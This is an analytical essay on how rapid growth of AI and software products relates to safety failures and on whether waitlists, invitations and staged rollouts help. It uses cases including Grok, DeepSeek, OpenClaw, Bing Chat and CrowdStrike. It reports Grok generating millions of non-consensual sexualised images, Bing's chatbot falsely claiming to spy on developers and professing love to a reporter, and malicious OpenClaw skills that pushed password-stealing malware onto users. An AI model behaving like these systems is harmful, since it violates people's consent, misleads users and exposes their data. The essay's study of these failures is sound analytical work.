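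Zoom responded by halting work on new features for 90 days so that its engineers could fix security problems, NDTV reported. In April it announced that it had formed a council of security chiefs and hired Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, as an adviser (Zoom, 2020). On 22 April it announced a version with stronger encryption. *FTC finalizes settlement with Zoom* (Bradbury) reports that the company promised end-to-end encryption to all users in June, after pressure from privacy activists, but did not offer a preview until October.

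Growth didn't prevent these repairs. The FTC's figure for April was 300 million, as Good Morning America reported, so Zoom grew by about another 50% while its engineers worked on security. AI companies could use the same kind of halt, because it frees staff without turning anyone away. But it works only for problems that engineers can fix, and wouldn't shorten a queue of conversations waiting for human review.

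The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two in January 2021. It requires Zoom to review the security of every software update before release and undergo an outside assessment every two years for 20 years. Rohit Chopra, one of the dissenters, objected that Zoom paid nothing and that affected users got no help. He also argued that deception had helped Zoom win its customers. If so, weak security contributed to the growth rather than resulting from it. The Mac web server fits this argument, since it removed a safeguard to make joining a meeting slightly easier. But the pandemic would have sent people to video calls anyway, and nobody knows how many would have chosen a competitor if Zoom had been honest.

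### DeepSeek's open database

DeepSeek's app topped Apple's US chart of free apps about a week after the company released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best at the time. The company then temporarily limited new registrations, citing a large-scale attack on its services. Trend Micro's *What Is DeepSeek AI?* (2025) also reports such an attack a week after launch.

Researchers at the security company Wiz examined DeepSeek because it was getting so much attention. They checked about 30 of its internet addresses for unusual openings and, within minutes, found a database that required no password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and the secret keys that programs use to identify themselves. Anyone who found the database could have taken full control of it. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz reported it.

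The oldest log entries dated from 6 January, two weeks before R1's release, but they don't show when the database was exposed. Somebody might have opened it to the internet after the surge began, perhaps while hurrying to keep the service running. It may equally have been a test machine that no one had thought to protect, since one of its addresses began with "dev", a common label for development systems. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without DeepSeek's own records.

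Limiting registrations reduced the number of new users but didn't fix the database fault, which would still have exposed existing users' chats. Someone has to check that a database has a password, but that doesn't require a slower launch.

Growth probably increased the amount of data at risk and shortened the time before someone reported the fault. CPO Magazine reported no clear sign of abuse but said it was very possible that others had found the database before Wiz, because finding it took only a standard scan.

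### How many images Grok made

Grok has an account on X, Elon Musk's social network, where users can ask it to alter a photograph and it posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, X let users do this with one click. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and use rose sharply. Using data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's output rose from about 35,000 images a day to about 490,000.

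Many of the images showed real women whom users had asked Grok to undress or pose sexually. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked some of the results by hand. *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, gives a broader estimate. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) gives a third.

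| | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | Photorealistic people in sexual poses, underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids | 65%, or 3 million |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% |

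The estimates differ partly because they measure different things, but together they leave little doubt that the true figure was in the millions. None of them shows how many images were made without consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate didn't have the prompts or the original photographs, so its 3 million includes pictures that were already sexualised and some that may show people who don't exist.

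Its estimate for children needs even more caution. It found 101 sexualised images of apparent children in its sample, which it scaled up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes the figure as "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse. This overstates the finding, because 23,000 is a central estimate, not a minimum, and the definition of sexualised images includes swimwear. Musk said he was not aware of any "naked underage images", which could be true even if the estimate is right.

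### Grok's missing limits

Grok was making such images before the surge. It produced sexual images of people without their consent in August 2024, when it gained an image generator, according to Lawfare. Former employees told the Washington Post about similar problems in 2025. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin) cites a person who worked with the image generator and recalled frequent requests to "undress" someone from the spring onwards. That person estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time.

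If that estimate is roughly right, the safeguard could not have become much worse. Even if Grok had begun to grant every such request, the number of images per request would have risen by only 11 percent. The rest of the increase must have come from more requests. The Grok case is therefore strong evidence that the harm count rose but weak evidence that the harm rate did, especially as nobody has published the share of sexualised images before the surge.

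X's other safeguards included filters, but these mostly matched images against known abuse material, so they could miss a picture that Grok had just made. Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal images, and struggled to find out whom to contact at xAI.

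xAI could have avoided most of the review work by training Grok to refuse such requests. A bigger review team wouldn't have solved the problem, because checking 490,000 images a day at ten seconds each would take a shift of about 170 people every day.

Its managers had also chosen to loosen the limits. After Musk became more involved in the company in spring 2025, he championed a measure of how many seconds people spent talking to Grok. Around the same time, xAI relaxed its rules on sexual material and stopped telling staff to skip such content when labelling training data. As at OpenAI, the company gave more weight to a measure of use before the failure. But X's staff had predicted the actual harm, whereas OpenAI's staff had a vague worry about flattery.

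xAI may have benefited from the results. Average daily downloads of Grok's app were 72 percent higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December, and the app entered Apple's top ten. News coverage and a new model could explain some of the rise. But the missing safeguard helped cause the surge, because people rushed to the image editor largely for what competitors refused to do.

### Paywalls and regulators

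X restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying users on 8 January, or 9 January according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate. This was just over a week after Musk's bikini post. The number of images then fell sharply; before the restriction, the lowest estimate was about 200,000 sexualised images of women per day.

On 14 January, X added limits on editing real people into revealing clothes. Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits on X's public account did not cover Grok's separate app and website. Reuters later found that Grok would still make sexualised images when users told it the person had not consented, as reported in The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician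 on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

A paywall reduces use without removing the fault. Linking accounts to payments might discourage abuse, but someone who wants these images badly enough will pay. In a lawsuit filed on 23 November 2026, Virginia argued that the change "simply made that generation profitable". AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon both accuse Musk's companies of breaking consumer protection law. The companies haven't lost either case. xAI, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it acts against abusive accounts and adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics.

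Regulators have moved more slowly than X did. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans in January, but formal investigations have taken much longer:

- In Canada, the privacy commissioner concluded in June that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law. Junet (2026), in *Grok, X et xAI épinglés au Canada pour des deepfakes sexualisés*, reports the finding that they launched the tool without sufficient protections or an adequate assessment.
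- In Britain, the communications regulator opened an investigation on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that it narrowed the case to illegal content on 14 October and had not yet issued even a provisional decision.
- In the EU, the European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, and the case was still undecided in early December. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect that same week.

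The Digital Services Act already applied to X and should have led the company to look for the danger before launch, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports treated Grok as a risk. A legal duty that takes effect when a platform reaches a certain size doesn't help if the company can leave its riskiest feature out of the report.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw can read its user's messages, log in to accounts and run programs. Users extend it with add-ons called skills, which anyone can publish on a site called ClawHub. The research paper *ClawdPwned* reports that OpenClaw had more than 141,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Stars are similar to bookmarks, so they indicate interest better than use.

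The count of exposed installations, those that strangers could reach over the internet, comes from the scanning company Censys, as reported by the security vendor Adversa AI. Later counts disagree. *OpenClaw Security Risks* (CyberDesserts, 2026) gives 135,000 for February and 63,070 for March, a difference that may reflect different scanning methods as much as any real fall. An exposed installation hasn't necessarily been broken into.

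The rise from 1,000 to 21,000 also doesn't show that users were becoming more careless, because the figures are counts, not rates. But as with Zoom, later users may have known less about security than the first enthusiasts, and OpenClaw relied on each user to set it up safely.

The harmful add-ons, by contrast, depended on criminals taking an interest in OpenClaw. At least 14 appeared between 27 and 29 January 2026, posing as cryptocurrency trading tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub*. By 1 February researchers had found more than 230, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026). The add-ons' instructions tricked people into installing programs that steal passwords.

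ClawHub's design made it easy to abuse, since a publisher needed only a week-old GitHub account. But a weakness like this does little harm until attackers know there is something to steal, and ClawHub's popularity attracted them within days. Organised abuse on Bluesky may have followed the same pattern, in which growth raises the rate of harm even though no safeguard has become weaker.

CyberDesserts reports audits that found roughly one in twelve add-ons harmful, when ClawHub had more than 13,700 add-ons. A user who installed five at random would have had about a 35 percent chance of getting at least one harmful add-on. The real risk was probably lower, because people don't choose at random and a few popular add-ons may account for most installations. There is no comparable audit from before the surge, so the early numbers may be low partly because nobody was checking.

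ClawHub responded to the reports by adding automatic scanners that check new add-ons and block the ones they flag. This raised the standard for add-ons without requiring a large review team. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five harmful add-ons that the scanners had not blocked between February and May. OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. Five is far fewer than the hundreds found earlier, but the two searches used different methods, and harmful add-ons that get past a scanner are harder to count.

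Moltbook, a forum where OpenClaw agents post and people mostly watch, opened in late January and attracted enormous attention within days. Its count of registered agents is a poor measure of growth, because one person could register any number of them. Security researchers soon found that outsiders could read and alter its database, a fault like DeepSeek's. Moltbook was only days old, so there was hardly any period before its growth in which the fault could have existed. For a product this new, it is more useful to ask whether anyone checked its security before it opened.

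### The products that didn't fail

These four cases were chosen because each combines sudden growth with a serious failure, so they can't show how often fast-growing products fail. They can show how a fault arose and sometimes whether it came before the surge.

The Gemini app is a counterexample because it grew suddenly with no known failure on the scale of Grok's. It gained about 200 million monthly users between July and October 2025, when Google added an image editor that became very popular. Its growth of about 44 percent was far slower than Zoom's, but the number of new users was huge, and they were using the same kind of feature that later caused trouble at Grok.

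Google's stricter rules may be part of the explanation. Siddiqui and colleagues report that the biggest AI companies have typically placed strict limits on making and editing images, to prevent abuse material and fakes of celebrities. Google also had long experience running products for very large audiences. Gemini and ChatGPT both had many more users than Grok, so audience size can't explain why Grok failed so badly.

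The comparison is imperfect because Grok posted its images in public, where a data company could count them, while Gemini returns images in private chats. Outsiders would find it much harder to detect millions of harmful images there, so the absence of a known failure is weaker evidence than it sounds. The success was also chosen for its outcome, as the four failures were, so it is no more representative than they are.

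Fame also affects which faults become known. Suppose growth has no effect on security, and 30 of every 100 products have a serious hidden fault. If researchers examine 90 percent of famous products and 10 percent of obscure ones, and find every fault in those they examine, the public will hear of 27 faults per 100 famous products and three per 100 obscure ones. Famous products would look nine times as dangerous even though they were equally safe. DeepSeek's database is an example, since Wiz looked for faults because DeepSeek was in the news.

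A fairer study would choose products before anyone knew how they had turned out. Researchers could take every app that entered the top ten of an app store in a given year, match each with a similar app that didn't, and run the same checks on both. They could scan for open databases, send every image editor the same forbidden requests, and try to date each fault. Wiz found DeepSeek's open database within minutes, so at least the first check would be quick. The researchers would also have to publish the checks that found nothing, which security companies have little commercial reason to do.

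## Waitlists, invitations and gradual rollouts

When X added one-click image editing to Grok, it didn't limit how many users could try the feature, and they made millions of sexualised images within days. Companies can use waitlists, invitation systems and gradual rollouts to control how many people receive a product and how soon. These methods don't usually control who gets access, so an abuser who joins the queue will get in eventually.

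### What a gate can do

The simplest benefit of a waitlist is that fewer people encounter a fault before anyone knows about it. In May 2022, OpenAI was admitting up to 1,000 people a week from the waitlist for its image generator, DALL·E 2. If a fault had taken ten weeks to find and fix, up to 10,000 people would have joined in that time. After OpenAI widened access that summer, more than a million people joined within a few months, and a fault that took as long to fix could have reached a hundred times as many.

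A slow rollout also gives the company time to fix a fault before most users encounter it. If nobody finds the fault before access widens, the slow rollout only postpones the harm by a few months. The benefit therefore depends on whether somebody looks for faults while access is limited and whether the company will keep it limited if they find one.

A waitlist also gives a company time to train reviewers. Suppose that every 1,000 users produce two flagged cases a day and that a reviewer can decide 100 a day. One reviewer can then cover 50,000 users, so a company that trains five new reviewers a month can admit 250,000 people a month without building up a backlog. To admit a million a month, it would need to train 20. This works only if the company sets the pace of admissions by the pace of training. If it later admits everyone still waiting on the same day, it creates the surge it was trying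 to avoid.

### Gates that protect servers

Many limits on access exist because companies are short of computing capacity. In late March 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT. Between 30 March and 1 April, many people couldn't create accounts or log in, and ChatGPT was sometimes unavailable. In *Issues with new sign ups*, OpenAI blames a surge in demand after it launched a new feature. It doesn't name the feature, but the dates fit the image generator.

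OpenAI had tested its systems under heavy simulated traffic, but the real rise in sign-ups and logins overwhelmed a central database. Apps that failed to connect kept retrying, which added to the load. In response, the company imposed rate limits and temporarily restricted traffic from some regions.

OpenAI imposed these restrictions to keep the service running, though they also slowed the surge and so may have given reviewers some relief. The fixes it planned afterwards would all help its systems handle the next spike. When restrictions depend on server capacity, a company can lift them as soon as it adds servers, whether or not it has trained more reviewers.

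Limiting access can also build demand, because people want what they can't easily get. Outsiders can seldom tell which motive matters most to a company. When OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019, some AI researchers called the decision a smart precaution and others called it a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, increasing the size of the model rather than the number of people with access. It published a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers set during training) in February 2019, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Anyone could download each version, and OpenAI couldn't withdraw the copies people had downloaded.

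*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse. Larger models tend to write more coherent text, so the company wanted to study the smaller ones first. OpenAI seems to have developed the plan along the way, since MIT Technology Review reported that the company first withheld the full model and changed to a "staged release" in May.

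Researchers ran several studies during the nine months. A Cornell University team asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's text was. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, from smallest to largest. The full version was twice the size of the next largest but scored only 0.19 points higher, and OpenAI gave that as a reason to release it. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute tested GPT-2 with four ideologies and showed that extremists could train it further to produce propaganda.

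OpenAI also watched online forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns. Its staff found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly by people with little technical skill, but no clear sign that anyone had built a harmful tool. They admitted they couldn't see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. The finding is also weak evidence about larger models, because OpenAI thought people would be more likely to misuse text generators that wrote more reliably. GPT-2, a small model, may not have been good enough to be worth misusing.

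None of this changed the model, and OpenAI released the full version roughly on schedule. The delay mainly helped people prepare. OpenAI published samples of the model's writing for researchers building detectors, and released its own detector, which caught about 95 percent of the full model's text. Three months earlier, OpenAI had estimated that a detector would probably need at least 99.9 percent accuracy to be useful.

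OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model also mattered less because other developers were building their own. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could build one. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that motivated people could reproduce the full model even if OpenAI never released it. The delay therefore mostly held back people who lacked the skill or money to build their own model, although OpenAI could most easily have spotted misuse by those same people.

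### GPT-3 and the wrong fears

OpenAI kept the next model, GPT-3, on its own servers. From June 2020, developers could apply to connect their programs to it, and OpenAI could monitor their use and revoke their access. OpenAI ended the waitlist on 18 November 2021.

By the end, the GPT-3 waitlist only loosely limited use. In March 2021, tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3 in more than 300 apps and producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to VentureBeat. If a typical answer had 100 words, that would be 45 million answers a day, and a fault that occurred once in a million answers would have appeared about 45 times a day. The waitlist also applied only to developers, so each app could have any number of users who didn't have to wait.

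OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had prepared mainly for political disinformation but found other kinds of misuse once people were using GPT-3. It stopped hundreds of people and groups who were trying to misuse the model, many of them for purposes such as advertising dubious medical products or acting out racist fantasies. Existing academic tests didn't cover many of the risks the company was seeing, so it built its own tests.

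One of the best uses of a gradual rollout is to find restrictions that hinder honest users without protecting anyone. OpenAI, for example, had limited the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier propagandists had written long, misleading articles by hand. When it let a small number of customers generate longer texts, it found that the limit had made little difference to how often people broke its rules. It came to think that short posts promoting misleading material might be the greater danger.

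OpenAI (2021) also credited the end of the waitlist to better safeguards, including models that followed instructions more closely, a free content filter for developers, and monitoring for misuse. It banned adult content because its system couldn't reliably tell harmful material from acceptable material. These are the company's own claims, and it had a commercial interest in admitting more users. But it also acknowledged mistakes about what it had feared and about its length limit, which makes that part of the account easier to believe.

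### DALL·E 2 and its open rival

OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 in spring 2022 to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, then began to admit people from the waitlist. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reports that users made over 3 million images in the first weeks. OpenAI flagged possible rule violations in fewer than 0.05 percent of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly. Reviewers confirmed about 30 percent of those flags, and OpenAI closed an account for each confirmed violation.

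Even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million images, reviewers would have had fewer than 1,500 flagged images to check in roughly six weeks, about 450 of them violations. A small team could handle that. By late September, 1.5 million people were making more than 2 million images a day. At the same rates, reviewers would have had up to 1,000 flagged images to check daily, about 700 of them false alarms.

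The early percentages may not have held, however, because the public was likely to break the rules more often than the first users. Those users were people OpenAI trusted, and it had asked them not to share realistic images that included faces. The figures also leave out any violation that OpenAI's software failed to flag, so they measure the workload better than the amount of misuse.

During the preview, OpenAI improved its text filters and automatic detection. Early users also reported biased images, and OpenAI used their reports to develop and evaluate a correction for prompts such as "firefighter", which describe a person without giving a race or gender. In the company's own evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) says that lessons from real use led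 the company to open DALL·E to everyone that September.

By then, people who didn't want to wait had an alternative. Stability AI had planned to release its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers first and to release the weights later. The weights are the trained parameters, which let anyone run the model on their own computer. Somebody leaked them 12 days after the first release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). After that, DALL·E's waitlist could still protect DALL·E users from the model's faults, but it could do little to stop a determined abuser from making a forbidden picture with Stable Diffusion.

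### Bing Chat's long conversations

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing, and admitted people from a waitlist. Red teaming of the model had begun in late summer 2022, and experts later carried out many rounds on the chatbot itself before the launch. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes the waitlist as a way to discover how people use and misuse the product before a broader release.

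*Bing Unbound* reports that within days the chatbot told a reporter from The Verge that it had spied on its developers through their webcams, and told one from the New York Times that it loved him and that he didn't love his wife. Fortune (2023) reported that users also caught it making more ordinary mistakes, such as failing to answer basic questions about the current year.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a series of posts for preview users, said that problems tended to start in conversations of 15 or more questions. The chatbot could lose track of which question it was answering, or copy the tone of a user who was provoking it. Microsoft also admitted that it hadn't fully foreseen that people would use the chatbot for entertainment. In the same week, users gave a thumbs-up to 71 percent of the answers they rated, so the average rating did not reveal these problems.

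About a week and a half after the launch, Microsoft limited Bing conversations to five questions and answers, with at most 50 a day. The limit cut off even harmless conversations after five questions, and users objected on social media. Microsoft's data had suggested that the limit would cause little disruption, since only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Microsoft soon raised the limits to six per conversation and 60 a day and planned to raise them further, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*.

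The waitlist worked fairly well here. Months of expert testing had not prevented the fault, but a limited audience exposed it in days, and Microsoft changed the product before opening it to the public. The waitlist was only partly responsible for this result. Microsoft could impose the limit quickly because the chatbot ran on its own servers, and an open launch would have exposed the fault at least as fast. The waitlist did reduce the number of people who used the chatbot before the change, though that number may still have been large, since the preview covered people in 169 countries.

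### How invitations spread Sora

OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos, on 30 September 2025. People in the United States and Canada needed an invitation to use it. The app still passed a million downloads in less than five days, faster than ChatGPT at its launch, according to ICAI's *OpenAI’s Sora App Surpasses 1 Million Downloads in Under Five Days*.

The design of Sora's invitation system helps explain why it did so little to limit growth. ETCentric's *OpenAI Sora 2 Vid Generator Has Sound and Social Features* reported that each new user received four codes to give to friends, and that people soon offered codes for sale although OpenAI forbade it. If 1,000 people start with four codes each and friends use every code, the next round brings in 4,000 people, the one after that 16,000, and after five rounds the app has about 1.4 million users. If friends use only one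 code in four, each round adds 1,000 people, and the total after five rounds is 6,000.

An invitation system slows growth only if each user brings in about one person or fewer. When each user has four codes and many people want to join, it can speed growth up. Sora's user count is less certain than its download count, because people could download the app without a code and OpenAI admitted some people directly.

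OpenAI built in some safeguards. Users could upload their own likeness and control who put it in videos, and downloaded videos carried a visible watermark. However, copyright owners had to ask OpenAI to keep their material out (Axios, *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos*, 2025). On launch day, The Economic Times' *OpenAI launches Sora 2, an AI video app to rival TikTok* (2025) quoted Stanford law professor Mark Lemley, who warned that OpenAI was inviting lawsuits.

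*OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama* (Field, 2025) reports that within days, users were making videos of SpongeBob as a Nazi and Pikachu as a criminal. Others made videos of dead public figures, who couldn't control their likeness in the app. *Sam Altman says Sora will add 'granular,' opt-in copyright controls* (Ha, 2025) reports that by 4 October, Altman had promised copyright owners more control, including an opt-in system.

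Limiting access couldn't have prevented the copyright problem, which came from a policy that OpenAI had chosen before launch. Outsiders had already criticised the policy, so a trial wasn't needed to discover the problem. Access limits also restrict how many people make videos but not how many watch them, and the people and companies whose images appeared in the videos had never signed up for access. One inventive user may do more harm to such outsiders than a thousand ordinary users.

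An invitation system may also improve users' behaviour. Bluesky's reports per user rose after it dropped invitations, but that is only weak evidence of such an effect.

### Testing updates in rings

Gradual rollouts have stronger evidence than waitlists because software companies have run and measured thousands of rollouts. Engineers usually divide users into groups called rings. They release an update to a small ring first and send it to the next one only if nothing serious goes wrong. Small rings limit what Microsoft calls the "blast radius", the part of its cloud service that a bad update can damage.

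Rings have weaknesses, which Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Velocity*, list from experience at Microsoft. People who volunteer for early versions aren't typical users. Measures such as the crash rate vary from day to day, so a simple before-and-after comparison reliably detects only large changes, of perhaps 10 percent or more. Microsoft's solution is to run an A/B test inside each ring. Xia and colleagues call this a controlled rollout and recommend steps like these:

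| Ring | Number of users | Usual length | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and staff volunteers | Under 100 to several hundred | Days to a week | No fault that worsens crashes or similar measures by about 10% |
| Staff who use the product regularly | Hundreds to thousands | Up to a week | The same, and no drop in use |
| Outside volunteers | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2 to 4 weeks | A direct benefit, and no damage to the main measures |
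| The public | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2 to 4 weeks or longer | Gains that outweigh any losses |

The conditions become stricter because larger groups reveal smaller effects. If a measure has an average μ and a standard deviation σ (how much it typically varies between users), the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 16σ² / (Δμ)²,

where Δ is the smallest relative change that the company wants to detect. Suppose that σ equals μ. Detecting a 10 percent change then takes 1,600 people per group, while detecting a 1 percent change takes 160,000.

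A trial of Microsoft Word for Android shows why companies shouldn't rely on what early users tell them. In 2017, the Word team tried a new default view that made documents easier to edit. Most volunteers who sent feedback said they loved it. But measured usage rose only among people who edited documents, about 30 percent of users. It fell among the rest, who just read documents, and the team redesigned the feature. A company that runs a chatbot preview will likewise hear most from its keenest users.

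The best figures on how many faults a rollout can catch come from Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, where engineers start hundreds of rollouts a day. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes software that detects failures, identifies the rollout that probably caused them and stops it. Over eight months of rollouts to the systems that run customers' virtual machines, it caught 155 critical failures at an early stage. About 92 percent of its decisions to stop a rollout were right, and no bad rollout to these systems caused a major outage.

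Li and colleagues mostly work at Microsoft. They had no comparison group without the software, so nobody knows how many of the 155 failures engineers would have caught anyway. But all 155 had got through earlier testing, which is good evidence that partial release finds faults that tests miss. Azure also has an advantage that AI companies lack, because most of its catastrophic failures happen within an hour of an update and a computer that crashes leaves a clear record. The researchers treat a fault that took more than 32 hours to appear as a hard case, but dependence on a chatbot would take much longer to show.

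### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike, which sells security software for company computers, released an update without rings at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. The small update was meant to help the software recognise new kinds of attack, but it crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had affected about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but many ran critical services.

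One part of the software expected 21 pieces of information about each event, but another supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for months because every earlier update of this type had accepted any value for the twenty-first item, so the software never needed to read it. The July update did require reading it, and the computer crashed when the software looked for a value that didn't exist. CrowdStrike's tests had missed the problem because they too accepted any value in that position (CrowdStrike, *External Technical Root Cause Analysis*, 2024).

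CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main software in rings, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, and then to other customers. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it did not use rings for these small updates. The updates were data, not program code, they had to keep pace with attackers, and several had already worked without trouble. The company therefore sent this one to every suitable Windows machine that was online.

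A gradual rollout could easily have caught this fault, because the affected machines crashed almost at once and in an obvious way. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 percent of them, about 85,000 would have crashed and it could have spared the rest. Withdrawing the update did not fix computers that had already crashed, and it took until 29 July for the number online to return to about 99 percent of its usual level. CrowdStrike has since introduced rings for these updates and lets customers choose when to receive them.

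AI companies also make changes that look too small to roll out in stages, such as rewriting a chatbot's system prompt or adjusting a filter. They can do this within hours, without releasing a new model. Sometimes that speed is essential, as when OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt to limit the damage from an update that had made it too flattering. But a new system prompt reaches as many people as a new model does, so a company that stages only its models has the same gap in its process that CrowdStrike had. Even an urgent change could go to 1 percent of users for an hour before it goes to everyone.

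### What a 1 percent rollout misses

Suppose a company gives a new chatbot version to a random 1 percent of its 800 million weekly users, and each of them has five conversations a week. Those 8 million people will have 40 million conversations in the first week, so a fault that occurs once in a million conversations should appear about 40 times. A full release would produce about 4,000 cases in the same week.

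The company still has to notice the fault. If one affected user in 50 complains, it can expect 0.8 complaints a week, which gives a 55 percent chance of receiving at least one in the first week and an 80 percent chance within two. That complaint would arrive among thousands about other things. The fault could therefore occur 80 times in two weeks, and the company could still see nothing unusual and release the version to everyone. The rule of three doesn't help here because it works only if someone recognises every failure.

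Some harms go unnoticed because the company doesn't measure them. For a harm that affects a small share p of users, the number of people needed in each group is roughly 16/(Δ²p), where Δ is the relative change to be detected. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Detecting a 10 percent rise in that share would take about 2.3 million people in each group, so a 1 percent rollout, which includes 8 million, could reveal it. But when OpenAI tested its flattering update, it measured votes and return visits rather than these signs.

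Harms that develop slowly, such as dependence or isolation, would take a much longer trial to detect. A company could keep the rollout at 1 percent for six months, but few would accept that delay while rivals released new models. A company could instead give the new version to almost everyone, keep a random 1 percent of users on the old one, and compare the two groups after six months. But if the new version proved harmful, 99 percent of users would already have had it for six months, so the result would mainly help the company correct its next version.

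Comparing users who have a new version with users who don't also misses harm that spreads beyond the first group. If pupils with a new version of a chatbot hand in essays they didn't write, teachers may stop setting essays for the whole class, including pupils who still have the old version. The two groups would then look the same, even though the new version had affected both.

A small group of early users can also be unrepresentative. Random selection solves this for existing users, but a waitlist starts with the people keen enough to sign up. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) acknowledges that a staged release may not reveal every use of a model and proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. The board could choose a wider range of testers than a company would, and testers wouldn't have to fear losing access if they published unflattering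 results.

### When a gate may be unnecessary

Staged release may not matter much for models that stay on a company's servers. If a new model can do little that the previous one couldn't, a slow start will reveal little. And if a company already tests well for dangerous abilities, leaves a margin for error and catches misuse as it happens, limiting access may add nothing. On this view, staged release is mainly a backup for weak safeguards elsewhere. The term "staged release" has also become vague. For GPT-2 it meant publishing larger and larger models, but for a chatbot it can mean almost any cautious start.

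The doubts about small improvements are reasonable when applied to a model's abilities, but not to the product built around it. Grok could already make sexual images of real people before X put the editor one click away. A company that looked only at the model's test scores would have seen no need for a gate. OpenAI's record in 2025 also suggests that a company can't yet count on the other safeguards to catch everything, which makes a gate more valuable as a backup.

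A company could also gradually expand what a model can do, instead of how many people can use it. It might first release a powerful model without letting customers fine-tune it on their own data, and without strong scaffolding, the software that helps a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Customers usually write their own scaffolding, but a company can make this harder by offering the model only through its own app, or by limiting and monitoring how often outside programs call it. It can also withhold its own best scaffolding at first. These limits would probably only slow skilled customers, but that might give the company enough time to check for serious problems.

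Gradual release is most clearly justified when a company plans to publish a model's weights, because it can't withdraw them or monitor how people use them. The company can first run the model on its own servers, learn from users, and publish the weights later, as Stability AI intended to do. This works only if nobody leaks the weights and no rival has already published an equally capable model.

### The missing comparison

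Nobody appears to have compared releasing an AI product with limited access to releasing the same product to everyone at once. The companies that ran limited previews wrote most of the accounts of them, and they changed several things while access was limited. OpenAI credits the DALL·E 2 preview with better filters, but its engineers might have improved the filters just as quickly after an open launch, with more examples to learn from but also more harm.

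A company with a waitlist could answer part of the question with little effort by admitting people in random order. Early and late entrants would then be similar, so if the late entrants experienced less harm in their first month, it would probably be because the product or its safeguards had improved. This wouldn't show whether the waitlist had helped reviewers, because both groups' cases would go into the same queue. To test that, the company would have to open the product gradually in some countries and all at once in others, with a separate review team for each group of countries. It could then compare the harm rate, the wait for review and the time from the first case of a harm to its correction.

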